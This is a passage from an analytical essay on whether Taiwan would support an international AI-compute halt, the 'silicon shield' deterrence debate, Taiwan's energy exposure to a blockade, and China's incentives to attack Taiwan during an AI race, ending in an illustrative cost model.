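Taiwan would gain little from this sacrifice. American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power. They would fall behind their plans, perhaps by years, but could still train models far above the draft's ceiling. And if China led the halt, Taiwan would be enforcing a Chinese policy against the one country that might defend it from China, and many Americans would conclude that Taiwan had changed sides.

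The best argument for refusing is that if superintelligence would kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues believe is likely, a government that could delay it should accept almost any loss, even the loss of its ally. Taiwan is one of very few places whose refusal would make a real difference to American AI companies. The argument is valid if one accepts the premise, but I doubt it would persuade a cabinet in Taipei. Taiwan's government would have to be more confident of the danger than the American government was, and confident that its refusal would be enough to prevent it. It would also be giving up its main protection against China, which it considers a certain threat, to reduce a threat that its own ally disputed.

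Taiwan could slow supply without refusing it. TSMC might expand more slowly than American customers wanted, or the ministry might ask for more paperwork on very large orders. Washington would notice a slowdown fairly soon, because TSMC reports its spending every quarter and its customers track their deliveries closely. Taiwan might therefore manage small delays, but it couldn't make delay a policy.

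I think the chance that Taiwan would openly refuse to supply chips is a few percent at most. Refusal would be more likely if Taiwan had already given up on American protection, since it would have less to lose by defying Washington. But it would then be much more exposed to Beijing, and its compliance with a Chinese-led halt would be hard to distinguish from surrender.

So a halt without the United States can't count on Taiwan. The halt's members would have to look to other suppliers, and the Netherlands is probably the most promising. ASML's chipmaking machines are as hard to replace as TSMC's factories, and the Dutch have allies in Europe and no neighbour threatening to annex them. Even if the Dutch agreed to withhold the machines, the effect would take years to appear.

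### A halt that Washington joins and later leaves

The United States might also join a halt and leave it later. A halt meant to last 20 years would span five presidential terms. If each administration independently had a 10% chance of leaving, the chance that one of them would leave is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. At 20% each, it is 67%. These figures are only illustrative, but the United States has left major agreements before, including the Paris climate agreement (twice) and the nuclear deal with Iran.

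If Washington joined a halt and later withdrew, Taiwan would already have laws in force, inspectors in its factories and a permit system that refused non-parties by default. Taiwan's government would have to decide to resume sales, and China and the other remaining parties would object. The draft's one-year notice period would give Taiwan time to look for a compromise.

I don't think these differences would hold for long. The Iran deal is a discouraging precedent. When the United States left it in 2018, the European governments stayed, and EU law forbade European companies to obey the renewed American sanctions. Many companies left Iran anyway. Total, the French oil company, gave up a large gas project because it could not risk its access to American banks and investors. TSMC depends on the United States far more than Total did. The comparison isn't exact, because Washington wanted Total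 to stop doing business with Iran, whereas it would want TSMC to sell chips, and American law can't compel a sale. But Washington could still use tariffs and weapons deliveries to put pressure on Taiwan.

Taiwan's promise in the ART to align its export controls with American ones might also affect whether it refuses chips to states outside a halt. *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle* (Yee 2026) treats what alignment requires as an open question. If it means that Taiwan's controls may not be looser than American ones, Taipei could keep refusing chips to non-parties after Washington left the halt. If it means matching American rules, Washington could treat a continued refusal as a breach.

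If the United States left the halt, Taiwan would probably keep the rules formally in place and go on refusing small non-parties for a while, but find a way to supply American companies within months. The obvious first step would be to exempt existing orders, which TSMC would welcome because it would have idle factories and customers ready to pay. That prospect weakens the halt even while the United States is still a member, because China would know that American companies could get chips again soon after the United States withdrew. China would want protection against this from the start, perhaps a limit on how much unused capacity TSMC may keep.

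### What could make Taiwan more willing

Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States must offset the uneven costs its AI controls impose on allied economies if it wants the controls to last. Compensation for a production cap would be expensive. The first two rows of the table of losses imply $52 billion to $78 billion of lost revenue a year, which at TSMC's current margin is $35 billion to $52 billion of gross profit. The true loss would be higher because idle machines still cost money. TSMC could recover some of it by charging more for the chips it was allowed to make, but it would have to charge more than five times as much to keep its AI revenue steady.

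The objection to annual payments is that a Congress that disliked the halt could end them in one budget, after Taiwan had already lost its market. A single payment at the start, for instance to buy and remove surplus packaging equipment, would be more credible. But Taiwan would then be selling part of the capacity that gives it leverage. And since foreign investors own most of TSMC, money paid to the company would do little for the suppliers and workers who lost business, so Taipei would want them to receive some of the money.

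Security commitments would be worth more to Taiwan than money. Scher and colleagues list security among the benefits that could attract members. But China would be very unlikely to lead a halt that included an American promise to fight for Taiwan. An American guarantee would be more plausible if China stayed out, but a later president could abandon it. Taiwan would do better to ask for things it can keep, such as having the weapons it has already ordered delivered before the controls begin.

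A seat in the regime, or at least a vote on which countries count as outsiders, would demand less of the other parties. It would also suit Taiwan's government, which wants recognition and has few ways to get it. The South African episode went badly partly because Taiwan acted alone in its own dispute, and a refusal backed by dozens of governments would be easier to defend. But China could block the seat. A vote wouldn't make up for the lost sales either, and it would make Taiwan a more visible target for every country it helped to exclude.

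Taiwan and the other chip suppliers could agree to refuse together. If South Korea withheld memory and the Netherlands withheld chipmaking machines at the same time, a state outside the halt would gain little by punishing Taiwan alone. This would work well against a middle power. Like the other options, it would be weaker against the United States, because South Korea relies on American troops and the Netherlands relies on NATO. Washington could press whichever supplier seemed most likely to give way.

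## Whether chip production deters a Chinese attack on Taiwan

Taiwan needs American protection from China, and that need limits what Taiwan can do with its chips. But many Taiwanese leaders believe the chips make a Chinese attack less likely. This idea, called the "silicon shield", combines two independent claims: that China holds back because it needs the chips, and that other countries would defend Taiwan because they need them.

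### From a newspaper column to a national argument

Both claims go back to a column by a former editor of an electronics magazine, written when Taiwan was the world's third-largest maker of computer hardware. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, Addison (2000) argued that an attack would wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies in the United States, Japan and Europe. He thought China's president, Jiang Zemin, must know this because he had once been electronics minister. Addison also argued that American dependence on Taiwan made US military intervention "highly probable". He compared it with the Gulf War of 1991, which he thought was more about protecting Kuwait's oil than about protecting Kuwait itself.

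The comparison is less reassuring than Addison intended. Other countries may have rescued Kuwait because of its oil, but the oil didn't deter Iraq from invading, and it was one of the things Iraq wanted.

Taiwanese politicians took up the idea as TSMC grew. President Tsai Ing-wen, in office from 2016 to 2024, said the chip industry supported national security, and her successor, Lai Ching-te, has suggested that other powers have a reason to prevent a conflict. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, was more careful. In a 2022 television interview quoted by the Taipei Times, he said an attacker might refrain "if that person's priority is for economic well-being". Much of the disagreement about the shield is over whether Chang's condition holds.

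### Whether China holds back because it needs the chips

The first claim has four premises:

1. China needs chips made in Taiwan and cannot soon replace them.
2. An attack would stop the supply.
3. China's leaders expect this.
4. They care more about that loss than about gaining Taiwan.

The second premise is the least doubtful. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to chip factories, and Bloomberg Economics (2026) expects that even precise strikes could damage the factories. Cyberattacks could cut off their power and water, and engineers might stay at home. China's leaders can presumably foresee this.

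The first premise, that China depends on Taiwan's chips, has weakened. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) cited an estimate that Chinese companies made only 6% of the semiconductors China used in 2020. Since then Huawei has become China's leading source of AI computing power, and the American rule of November 2026 stopped TSMC's remaining 7-nanometre work for Chinese AI designers, so an attack would no longer deprive them of that supply. But China still depends on Taiwan for older chips and for the processors in many of the phones and computers that Chinese factories assemble.

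Expectations of future trade may matter more than current trade. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence on trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect the trade to continue. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, add that trade volume didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and that Russia later redirected its energy exports with manageable disruption. Each new export control gives Beijing another reason to expect less trade with TSMC, which weakens the deterrent effect of China's dependence on Taiwanese chips.

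The fourth premise is the hardest to judge. Bloomberg Economics reports that Xi Jinping treats unification as central to the Communist Party's legitimacy and might order an assault, despite the risks, if he thought Taiwan was about to declare independence. In December 2021 China's Taiwan Affairs Office said the pursuit of unification was "definitely not for TSMC". A government would say that whatever its motives, but China's claim to Taiwan predates TSMC by decades.

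Chinese leaders have also been willing to wait. McKinney and Harris quote Mao Zedong telling Henry Kissinger in 1975 that Taiwan might return "in a hundred years", and that he would not want it back yet. They also point out that a ruinous war would make it impossible for the party to meet its promised modernisation targets for 2035 and 2049. This suggests that economic costs restrain Beijing while it believes time is on its side. But war is most likely if Beijing decides that waiting means losing Taiwan for good, and the loss of chips would probably matter least to it then.

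### What a war would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year. It also modelled a year-long blockade.

| Loss of GDP in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| Taiwan | 40% (an assumption based on other wars) | 12.5% |

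The neighbours would suffer badly in a war too. South Korea would lose 23% of its GDP and Japan 14.7%.

The method adds up three kinds of damage, the first of which is the shortage of chips. Losing Taiwan's factories would remove 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. In the model, industries that use chips cut their output roughly in proportion. In a war, China would also stop exporting its own chips and ships would stay away, so production of advanced electronics outside China would fall by 75%. The method then uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how the damage spreads, for instance from car factories to metal producers.

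The second is lost trade. In the war scenario, trade between the United States and China stops, American allies and China impose 50% tariffs on each other, and ports across East Asia lose capacity. For each industry, the model counts only the larger of the chip loss and the trade loss, to avoid counting the same lost output twice. The third is a financial shock about as severe as the one after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

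The estimated cost has been stable. Bloomberg's first estimate, which Taiwan News reported in 2024, was $10 trillion, or 10% of world GDP. Strategic Analysis' *What a Taiwan war would mean* still relied on the newer figure in June 2026. The US National Security Council had earlier estimated that losing TSMC alone could cost more than $1 trillion, but that estimate is much narrower because it leaves out sanctions and most of the lost trade.

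The war figure overstates the deterrent effect of Taiwan's chip production, because China would lose its American trade in such a war even if Taiwan made no chips. The blockade figure is a better guide because most of that loss comes from chips. The proportional assumption could be wrong in either direction. Stockpiles would reduce the loss, while a halt in all production that depends on chips would push the world's loss in a war above 15%.

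China's estimated loss of 8.9% would be severe for any government, and it is nearly three times America's. But the estimate covers only one year, and Beijing would expect to keep Taiwan permanently. *Costly Conflict*, from USIP, a research institute founded by Congress, concludes that it is unclear how much loss Xi would accept.

### Whether others would fight for the chips

The second claim needs a different set of premises:

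1. Other countries, above all the United States, need Taiwan's chips.
2. An attack would stop the supply.
3. Fighting would save enough of the supply to be worth the cost.
4. China expects them to fight, and this deters it.

The first two are well supported for 2026, but the third is doubtful. If China invaded, the war would probably ruin the factories that the United States would be fighting to protect. Chang said in 2022 that in a war "everything will be destroyed". Before an attack, Washington has good reason to threaten to intervene. Once missiles have hit the factories, intervening can't restore the chip supply for years, so an American president would need other reasons to fight. A blockade leaves the factories standing, so breaking it could restore the supply. The second claim is therefore stronger for a blockade than for an invasion.

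The United States had other reasons to protect Taiwan long before chips mattered. President Truman put the Seventh Fleet between China and Taiwan in 1950. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) cited this longer history in calling the silicon shield a myth, since Taiwan has been a chip power for two decades at most. This history shows that American support doesn't depend on chips, but chips could still add to it.

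Chips do not seem to have strengthened American commitments to Taiwan much. In 2026, American companies depended on TSMC more than ever, but Trump was calling an arms package a bargaining chip. Strategic Analysis noted that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, did not mention Taiwan in a speech that summer, a year after he promised to "fight and win" if deterrence failed. Support might have been even weaker without the chips, but nobody can observe that. Some Americans regard the dependence as a danger to their own country, a worry reflected in the title of Goldstein (2026), *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*.

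### What China would gain by capturing the factories

China might also invade to take the factories for itself. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in October 2022 that this would fail. He compared TSMC to a golden hen that would lay no golden eggs for China, according to Bloomberg's *No need to blow up TSMC in China war*.

He reasoned that TSMC can't work alone. Its EUV machines need parts and engineers from ASML, and its other machines need the same from American and Japanese companies. Japan supplies much of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern. The designs come from customers such as NVIDIA and Apple, who would not send them to a factory under Chinese occupation. The machines already in place would run for a while and then fail one by one. ASML's machines might not run at all, because according to press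 reports in 2024, the company assured the Dutch government that it could disable them remotely.

The staff would be as hard to replace as the equipment. Experienced engineers adjust thousands of process steps, and many of them would flee, refuse to work or work badly.

Pham and Scholten base their account of the shield on these dependencies. They argue that if TSMC could make its best chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a reason to invade, because it could seize the plants and reach the technical frontier at once. They compare the actual supply chain to a testudo, the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. In their view, the suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States protect Taiwan as much as TSMC does.

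China would still gain something from capturing Taiwan's chip factories. Its engineers could study the machines and process documents, which might help SMIC, and China might be able to keep the factories for older chips running because they depend less on the newest foreign equipment. These gains look small compared with what China would lose in a war. Even a peaceful takeover might not secure the chip supply, since Bloomberg Economics expects that Washington could extend its export controls to the island.

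If Taiwan's chip factories would stop working after an attack, China would lose only one motive for attacking, which is to capture them. That would not dissuade a government that wants Taiwan for political reasons.

### The "Broken Nest" proposal

McKinney and Harris wanted to make the loss of the factories certain if China invaded. They believed that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. So they proposed deterrence by punishment, which would threaten China with unbearable costs after an invasion rather than with defeat.

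Under McKinney and Harris's proposal, Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, perhaps with an automatic mechanism so that Beijing could not hope Taiwan would change its mind. The United States would plan to evacuate the engineers and lead an embargo on chips for China. Taiwan could also aim missiles at SMIC's factory in Shanghai. McKinney and Harris cite Sweden as a precedent because it threatened to wreck its iron mines to deter a German invasion in the Second World War.

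The other half of the plan is to reassure Beijing that it would not lose Taiwan by choosing not to attack. Washington would state clearly that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence.

Taiwanese officials rejected the idea of demolishing the factories. Chen said that foreign suppliers could stop production without anyone destroying a plant. The defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that Taiwan's war games included no evacuation of TSMC's engineers, Taiwan News reported. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Will Defend TSMC From US Bombing*, Taiwan would protect the factories even against an American attack.

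Scholars also objected to the idea of blowing up TSMC. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that this would help China during the war, because Taiwan's forces need advanced chips for their missiles. It recommends an embargo on chips for China instead, which it says would produce the same fear more effectively.

The embargo argument is persuasive. If an invasion would stop TSMC's output anyway, explosives add little to the punishment except permanence. Without them, China might hope to restart the plants years later, once foreign governments had tired of the embargo. But the threat would give allies less reason to come to Taiwan's aid, and a false alarm could set off an automatic mechanism. The threat also wouldn't deter a blockade without an invasion. The reassurance is probably the more useful half of the plan, since it addresses the situation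 in which Beijing would care least about economic loss.

### How a blockade or quarantine would work

A blockade uses military force to stop ships and aircraft from reaching a place. A quarantine is a milder version that China would present as law enforcement. In a scenario described by Bloomberg Economics, it might start with Beijing announcing that ships bound for Taiwan must pass Chinese customs. China's coast guard would stop and inspect some of them, with warships waiting nearby, and aircraft would have to declare their cargo or land in China first. China could tighten or relax the inspections from week to week.

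Taiwan is badly placed to resist because it imports about 96% of its energy. The table uses 2025 and 2026 figures from *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

| Source | Share of electricity | Stock on the island |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 48% | 12 days |
| Coal | 35% | 40 days |
| Renewables | 13% | Not applicable |
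| Nuclear | 1% | Last reactor closed in May 2025 |

Taiwan also has about 140 days' supply of crude oil, but oil generates little of its electricity. Gas is the weak point because ships carry it as a very cold liquid (LNG) that is difficult to store. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026) puts the gas reserve at 11 days and says Taiwan will raise it to 14 from 2027.

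A partial cut-off would take longer to work. If *R* is the reserve in days and *f* is the fraction of normal shipments that still arrive, then

days until the gas runs out = *R* / (1 − *f*).

Taiwan's natural gas reserve would last 11 days with no shipments, 22 days if half the ships got through, and 55 days if four-fifths did. The larger reserve it plans would last 14, 28 and 70 days. Rationing and burning more coal would stretch these times further. A Taiwanese public think tank estimates that the island could last more than 40 days without any imports if it used all its stocks.

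TSMC uses 9% of Taiwan's electricity, and CSIS expects its share to reach 15% around 2030. Without gas, Taiwan would have about half its normal electricity supply, and TSMC would need more than a sixth of that to keep running. If coal ran out too, TSMC would need over two-thirds of the output from renewables. An elected government could hardly keep supplying TSMC while hospitals and homes lost power, so chip production would probably stop well before Taiwan ran out of electricity.

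### What the Iran war did to Taiwan's gas supply

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, cut off a large part of Taiwan's gas supply without China's involvement. In *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*, written for the French institute Ifri, Simorre (2026) calculated that Qatar had supplied 34% of the island's LNG in 2025, enough for about 16% of its electricity. Iran's retaliation damaged Qatar's main gas plant and nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar's tankers leave the Gulf. QatarEnergy suspended its obligations under some long-term contracts for up to five years.

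Taiwan did not run short of gas. The Taipei Times reported that it replaced 22 Qatari cargoes due in March and April, partly with American and Australian gas originally bound for Japan and South Korea. But the replacements were expensive. Simorre reports that the state importer, CPC, expected to pay an extra $6.5 billion for gas and oil by the middle of the year, a cost the state largely absorbed.

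Chipmakers also depended on Qatar for 86% of their helium, which they use for cooling and finding leaks. TSMC recycles most of its helium and reported no significant impact, while smaller companies paid much higher prices.

The disruption lasted longer than Taiwan had hoped. In June, CPC thought Qatari gas might return from early September (Liu 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). In July, the government brought its winter fuel planning forward as the fighting spread to the Red Sea (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*). By mid-October, Bousso expected Gulf shipments to stay heavily curtailed until the war reached a durable end (Bousso 2026, *Middle East LNG industry remains hostage of Iran war*).

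Taiwan coped with losing a supplier because it could buy from others, but in a blockade even willing suppliers' ships couldn't reach it. Chen Chung-hsien, a Taiwanese energy official, made the same point about reserves stored abroad, telling the Taipei Times that Taiwan must be able to bring them in even during hostilities with China.

The war also showed how little force it takes to close a sea route. Iran closed the strait, which many observers had thought it could not do, largely by threatening ships, and cheap drones endangered very expensive facilities. Silver (2026), in *The Strait of Hormuz crisis threatened Asia's oil and gas lifeline*, reported that higher production elsewhere and large stockpiles had spared Asia the worst shortages. The world has no comparable reserve of advanced chips, and Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade of Taiwan to use up inventories within weeks.

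### Whether the shield deters pressure or invites it

Chips give China a strong reason to avoid a full blockade, which Bloomberg Economics estimates would cost it 8.9% of GDP, but much less reason to avoid a quarantine. Chips are light and mostly leave Taiwan by air, so China could let them out, and let in the chemicals and parts the factories need, while its coast guard delayed gas tankers. Bloomberg also modelled a rise in tensions that could include Chinese attempts to control traffic in the waters around Taiwan. It considers this the most likely of its five scenarios and estimates that it would cost China only 0.6% of GDP.

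A selective quarantine would also weaken the case for foreign intervention. As long as chips kept arriving, American companies would have little reason to want a confrontation with the Chinese navy. If the power then failed and deliveries stopped, customers might press Taipei to accept Chinese inspections as the quickest way to restart production. Beijing could then use the need for chips to pressure Taiwan through Taiwan's own friends. During the gas crisis, Beijing had already said that unification would solve Taiwan's energy shortages.

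Foreign dependence can also help Taiwan. Simorre suggests that Japan and South Korea cooperated over the gas cargoes partly because they wanted chip production to continue. This is some of the best evidence for the second claim, although giving up a cargo is a much smaller favour than fighting. Taiwan is also buying more American gas, and China might hesitate to stop a tanker carrying it.

Taiwan's chip production probably makes a full blockade less attractive to China but leaves Taiwan exposed to milder pressure. China's reasons for applying that pressure are mostly political rather than about chips, but chip production makes Taiwan's electricity supply a more valuable target. Larger gas stocks and a restarted nuclear plant would reduce this vulnerability more than another chip factory would.

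### What would count as a test

Pham and Scholten have the most systematic evidence that supply chains deter war. In their peer-reviewed study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), they compare international crises to see which combinations of conditions go with escalation. They find that complex supply chains promote peace on the whole and warn that moving production home could make war more likely. Because the study only examines crises, it can't count those that trade prevented or explain why a crisis began. Taiwan's chips also have few historical parallels, and Pham and Scholten use them to illustrate the mechanism rather than to test it.

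An older school of thought holds that interdependence leads to conflict rather than deterring it, because it makes states vulnerable. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* attributes this view to Kenneth Waltz and Robert Gilpin, two prominent theorists of international relations. It accepts that dependence gives other states something to exploit, as Europe found with Russian gas.

The shield could also make Taiwan complacent. In *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, Fan (2026) reports that David Feith, a former American security official, called Taiwan's role in AI irreplaceable for the foreseeable future but warned against underinvesting in the island's defence. Taiwan's opposition has resisted larger defence budgets, though faith in chips is not its only reason.

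The lack of a Chinese attack on Taiwan so far should make a neutral observer only slightly more confident that chip production deters one. For example, if chip production cut the chance of an attack in any year from 2% to 1%, it would have raised Taiwan's chance of avoiding one over the 26 years since Addison's column from 59% to 77%. China also did not attack the main island in the decades before Taiwan had a chip industry worth protecting.

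Changes in Chinese behaviour are more informative. Bloomberg Economics' index of tension in the strait peaked around August 2022, when the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei, and rose again after Lai took office in 2024. The first broad American controls on AI chips came in October 2022, and the index has stayed below its August peak since. Military pressure therefore seems to follow politics more than access to chips, which counts modestly against the claim that access to chips restrains Beijing. The cut-off of November 2026 will be another test of that claim. A sudden increase in pressure soon afterwards, with no political trigger, would suggest that the claim was right. China's forces are growing anyway, so a gradual increase would not be evidence for it.

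If China announces customs inspections but exempts chips and chipmaking supplies, that would be good evidence that Beijing wants to protect the chip supply and has found a way to pressure Taiwan without disrupting it. TSMC will start packaging AI chips in Arizona later, perhaps in 2028 or 2029. If American support for Taiwan weakens as that capacity grows, the support probably depended partly on chips.

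## How the contest over AI changes China's incentives toward Taiwan

American AI companies depend on Taiwan's chip factories far more than Chinese companies do. If Beijing came to fear American AI, it might therefore prefer the factories to stop, whereas believers in the silicon shield assume that China wants them to keep running.

### The preventive motive

A state fights a preventive war when it expects a rival to become much stronger and would rather fight before that happens. For Taiwan, the argument goes like this:

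1. The first country to build sufficiently advanced AI could gain decisive power over every other country.
2. American developers need a steady supply of new chips from Taiwan to build it.
3. China can buy few of those chips, so it would lose less than the United States if production stopped.
4. China could stop production by attacking or blockading the island.
5. So the closer China's leaders think the United States is to decisive AI, the more reason they have to attack.

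Most of these premises come from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and doubt that its rivals would wait for it to gain that advantage. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

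They also argue that an invasion of Taiwan would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI. The West has no other source for its best chips, while China spends about as much on its own chip industry each year as the US provides in total under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. They think an invasion could end the West's advantage in chips and give China a decisive advantage in AI.

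Hendrycks and colleagues use this to argue for building chip factories in the West, not to predict an invasion. They expect a state trying to stop a rival's AI project to spy on it first, then tamper with training runs or chip factories, then launch cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply. They think missile strikes on data centres would probably be unnecessary. A government with these options would have less need to invade Taiwan.

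Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), two researchers at Washington institutions, give the fullest version of the argument in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. They add that an attack meant to slow American AI would work better now than later, because losing Taiwan will hurt American AI less as TSMC builds more factories in the United States. They also point to political dates that fall close together. Xi Jinping has ordered the army to be ready to invade by 2027, the Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028.

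TSMC's move abroad probably gives Beijing little reason to rush an attack on Taiwan this decade. By the rough estimate given earlier, TSMC could finish only about 7% of its AI processors without Taiwan in 2030, so an attack that year would still cut off the rest. Fast progress in AI would be a stronger reason to rush.

### How much an attack would slow American AI

An attack on Taiwan would stop the supply of new chips, but American companies would keep the ones they had. If American computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, and an attack stopped all of that growth, then after *t* years

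share of expected capacity missing = 1 − 2.6<sup>−*t*</sup>.

After six months, American developers would have 38% less capacity than they had expected. The shortfall would grow to 62% after a year and 85% after two years. The true shortfall would be smaller because companies hold some inventory and factories elsewhere would keep producing.

Timing weakens the argument that China would attack Taiwan to prevent an American breakthrough in AI. Chinese leaders would feel most pressure to act when American developers seemed months from a breakthrough. By then, an attack on Taiwan would come too late to do much, and sabotaging a data centre would work faster. To cause a long delay, they would have to attack Taiwan a year or two in advance, when they would have much weaker evidence that a breakthrough was coming.

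China would also need time to benefit. If it had a tenth of America's computing power and could double that each year with its own chips, it would need more than three years to catch up, even if America's computing power had stopped growing. Doubling would be hard in wartime because Chinese chip factories use foreign machines and materials, and sanctions would cut off many of them. In peacetime, China can build up its industry without risking those sanctions.

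*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to superintelligence, argues that China would probably notice an American project that was close to succeeding, because energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements would reveal it. China might then refrain from attacking only if it thought its own chance of winning the race was good enough. By that reasoning, China has less reason to attack while the race is close. In September 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reported a general belief that the American lead was months rather than years, though its true size was hard to assess.

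### The Intelligence Rising games

Researchers have used role-playing games to study whether governments would fight over AI, because nobody has observed a government making that decision. In *Intelligence Rising*, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two more play technology companies. Each team chooses policies and research projects in secret, and a facilitator decides the outcomes, partly by rolling dice.

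*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, drawn from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses. Five had 20 to 60 players each and took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. At least 39 included people who were working in AI development or governance, or training to do so.

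In around a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main factor in China's actions toward Taiwan. China's players invaded and took over TSMC's factories, which significantly set back Western AI companies. In some games, China also restarted the factories for its own use.

Over the whole series of games, however, Taiwan came up often without deciding the outcome, and chip supply interruptions slowed AI progress without stopping it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were more worried that, near the end of quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader, often through computer networks, to keep it from finishing its most advanced AI.

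These games are weak evidence about what China would do. Thirty-four of the 43 took place in Britain, the United States and continental Europe, eight were online and one was in Singapore, so the people playing Xi Jinping were mostly young, educated Westerners. They did not have to answer to the Communist Party or live through any war they started. The designers also had AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and made the most advanced systems as transformative as the invention of farming. Players therefore didn't have to judge the premise most in doubt, that AI would be decisive.

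The "third" is also an impression rather than a careful count, since facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. It comes from the recollections of three people who designed the game, ruled on what happened in it and co-wrote the paper. The games also conflict with what is known about the factories, which would probably stop working under occupation.

The games show that informed people readily think of attacking Taiwan to get ahead in AI, but not how likely a government is to do it. *The Manhattan Trap* cites the same games as evidence that the losing side in a race would fight, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

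### What Chinese officials and analysts say

China's Taiwan Affairs Office commented on chips several times in the second half of 2026. In July it accused Taipei of helping the United States seize the island's best industries, after Taiwan approved another $20 billion for TSMC's American subsidiary, according to Global Times' *Taiwan island's DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island's competitive industries* (2026). In November its spokesperson Zhu Fenglian said that attempts to contain China's technology would never halt its progress, according to Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S* (2026). Neither statement mentioned superintelligence or threatened force over AI.

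That is only slight evidence against the preventive motive, since a government that feared it was losing would have good reason to hide its fear. But some of the confidence may be real. Xinhua reported that China's computing power for AI was 146% higher at the end of September 2026 than a year earlier, or about 2.5 times as much. If the official figure is right and measures roughly the same thing as Epoch AI's, China was nearly keeping pace with the world despite the export controls.

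Chinese executives have been less confident. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick quote the head of Huawei's cloud business as saying in 2024 that "nobody will deny that we are facing limited computing power in China". The chief executive of DeepSeek has called the lack of advanced chips his company's biggest challenge.

It is unclear whether China's leaders believe that AI could be decisive. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think Beijing may see hype in American forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Their reason is that Beijing seems more interested in using AI in robots and other applications. In September 2025, Defense One reported that Chinese state media were increasingly taking up predictions of AGI by 2029, and said this made China's harassment of Taiwan look more menacing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026)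 warns that even if China isn't racing now, talk of a race could push it into one.

Sherry Hsiao argues in a Council on Foreign Relations article that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Xi wants unification whatever the island produces, and Beijing is already preparing to do without TSMC. In July 2026, *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report that China's commerce ministry might ban Chinese companies from using foreign chip foundries. Hsiao reasons that if Beijing wanted to capture TSMC's factories, it would not be cutting its own companies off from them.

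This is a good reply to the idea that China would invade to get the factories, but a weak one to the preventive argument. The less China needs TSMC, the less it loses by stopping TSMC's production. If Huawei and SMIC succeed, China will have less reason to fear American AI but less reason to protect the chip supply. It's hard to say which effect would be larger.

Many analysts think chips hardly matter to Beijing's decision about Taiwan. The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan's Semiconductors are Irrelevant* says that chip manufacturing is on everyone's mind "except Beijing's". McKinney and Harris (2024) consider an invasion likely within ten years and attribute the danger to changes inside China, Taiwanese politics and worse relations with Washington.

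Some Chinese scholars are already planning for Taiwan after unification. *After the Invasion* (Blanchette and McGregor, 2026) describes an August 2024 paper in which researchers at a Xiamen think tank urged Beijing to set up a shadow government for Taiwan immediately. People who plan to govern the island permanently want it for reasons that will outlast the AI race.

The evidence suggests that AI is at most a secondary motive for China in 2026. It would matter more if Beijing were already close to war for political reasons, or if Chinese leaders came to share the most dramatic American expectations about AI.

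### A worked model of China's incentives

A simple model can show how a halt might change these incentives. All its numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. They describe the decision as China's leaders might see it:

- War costs China 100, from casualties, sanctions, lost trade and the risk of defeat.
- Capturing the factories is worth 5 in expectation, because they would probably stop working.
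- Stopping rivals' supply of chips is worth 60 in a race, but only 10 if China trusts that a halt has stopped its rivals anyway.
- Losing access to Taiwan's AI chips costs China 40 if it can buy them, and 5 if it can't.

The margin against war is the amount by which the costs exceed the benefits:

margin = cost of war + lost access − captured factories − denial of chips to rivals.

| Situation | War | Lost access | Captured factories | Denial to rivals | Margin |
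|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, China cut off | 100 | 5 | 5 | 60 | 40 |
| Race, China can buy chips | 100 | 40 | 5 | 60 | 75 |
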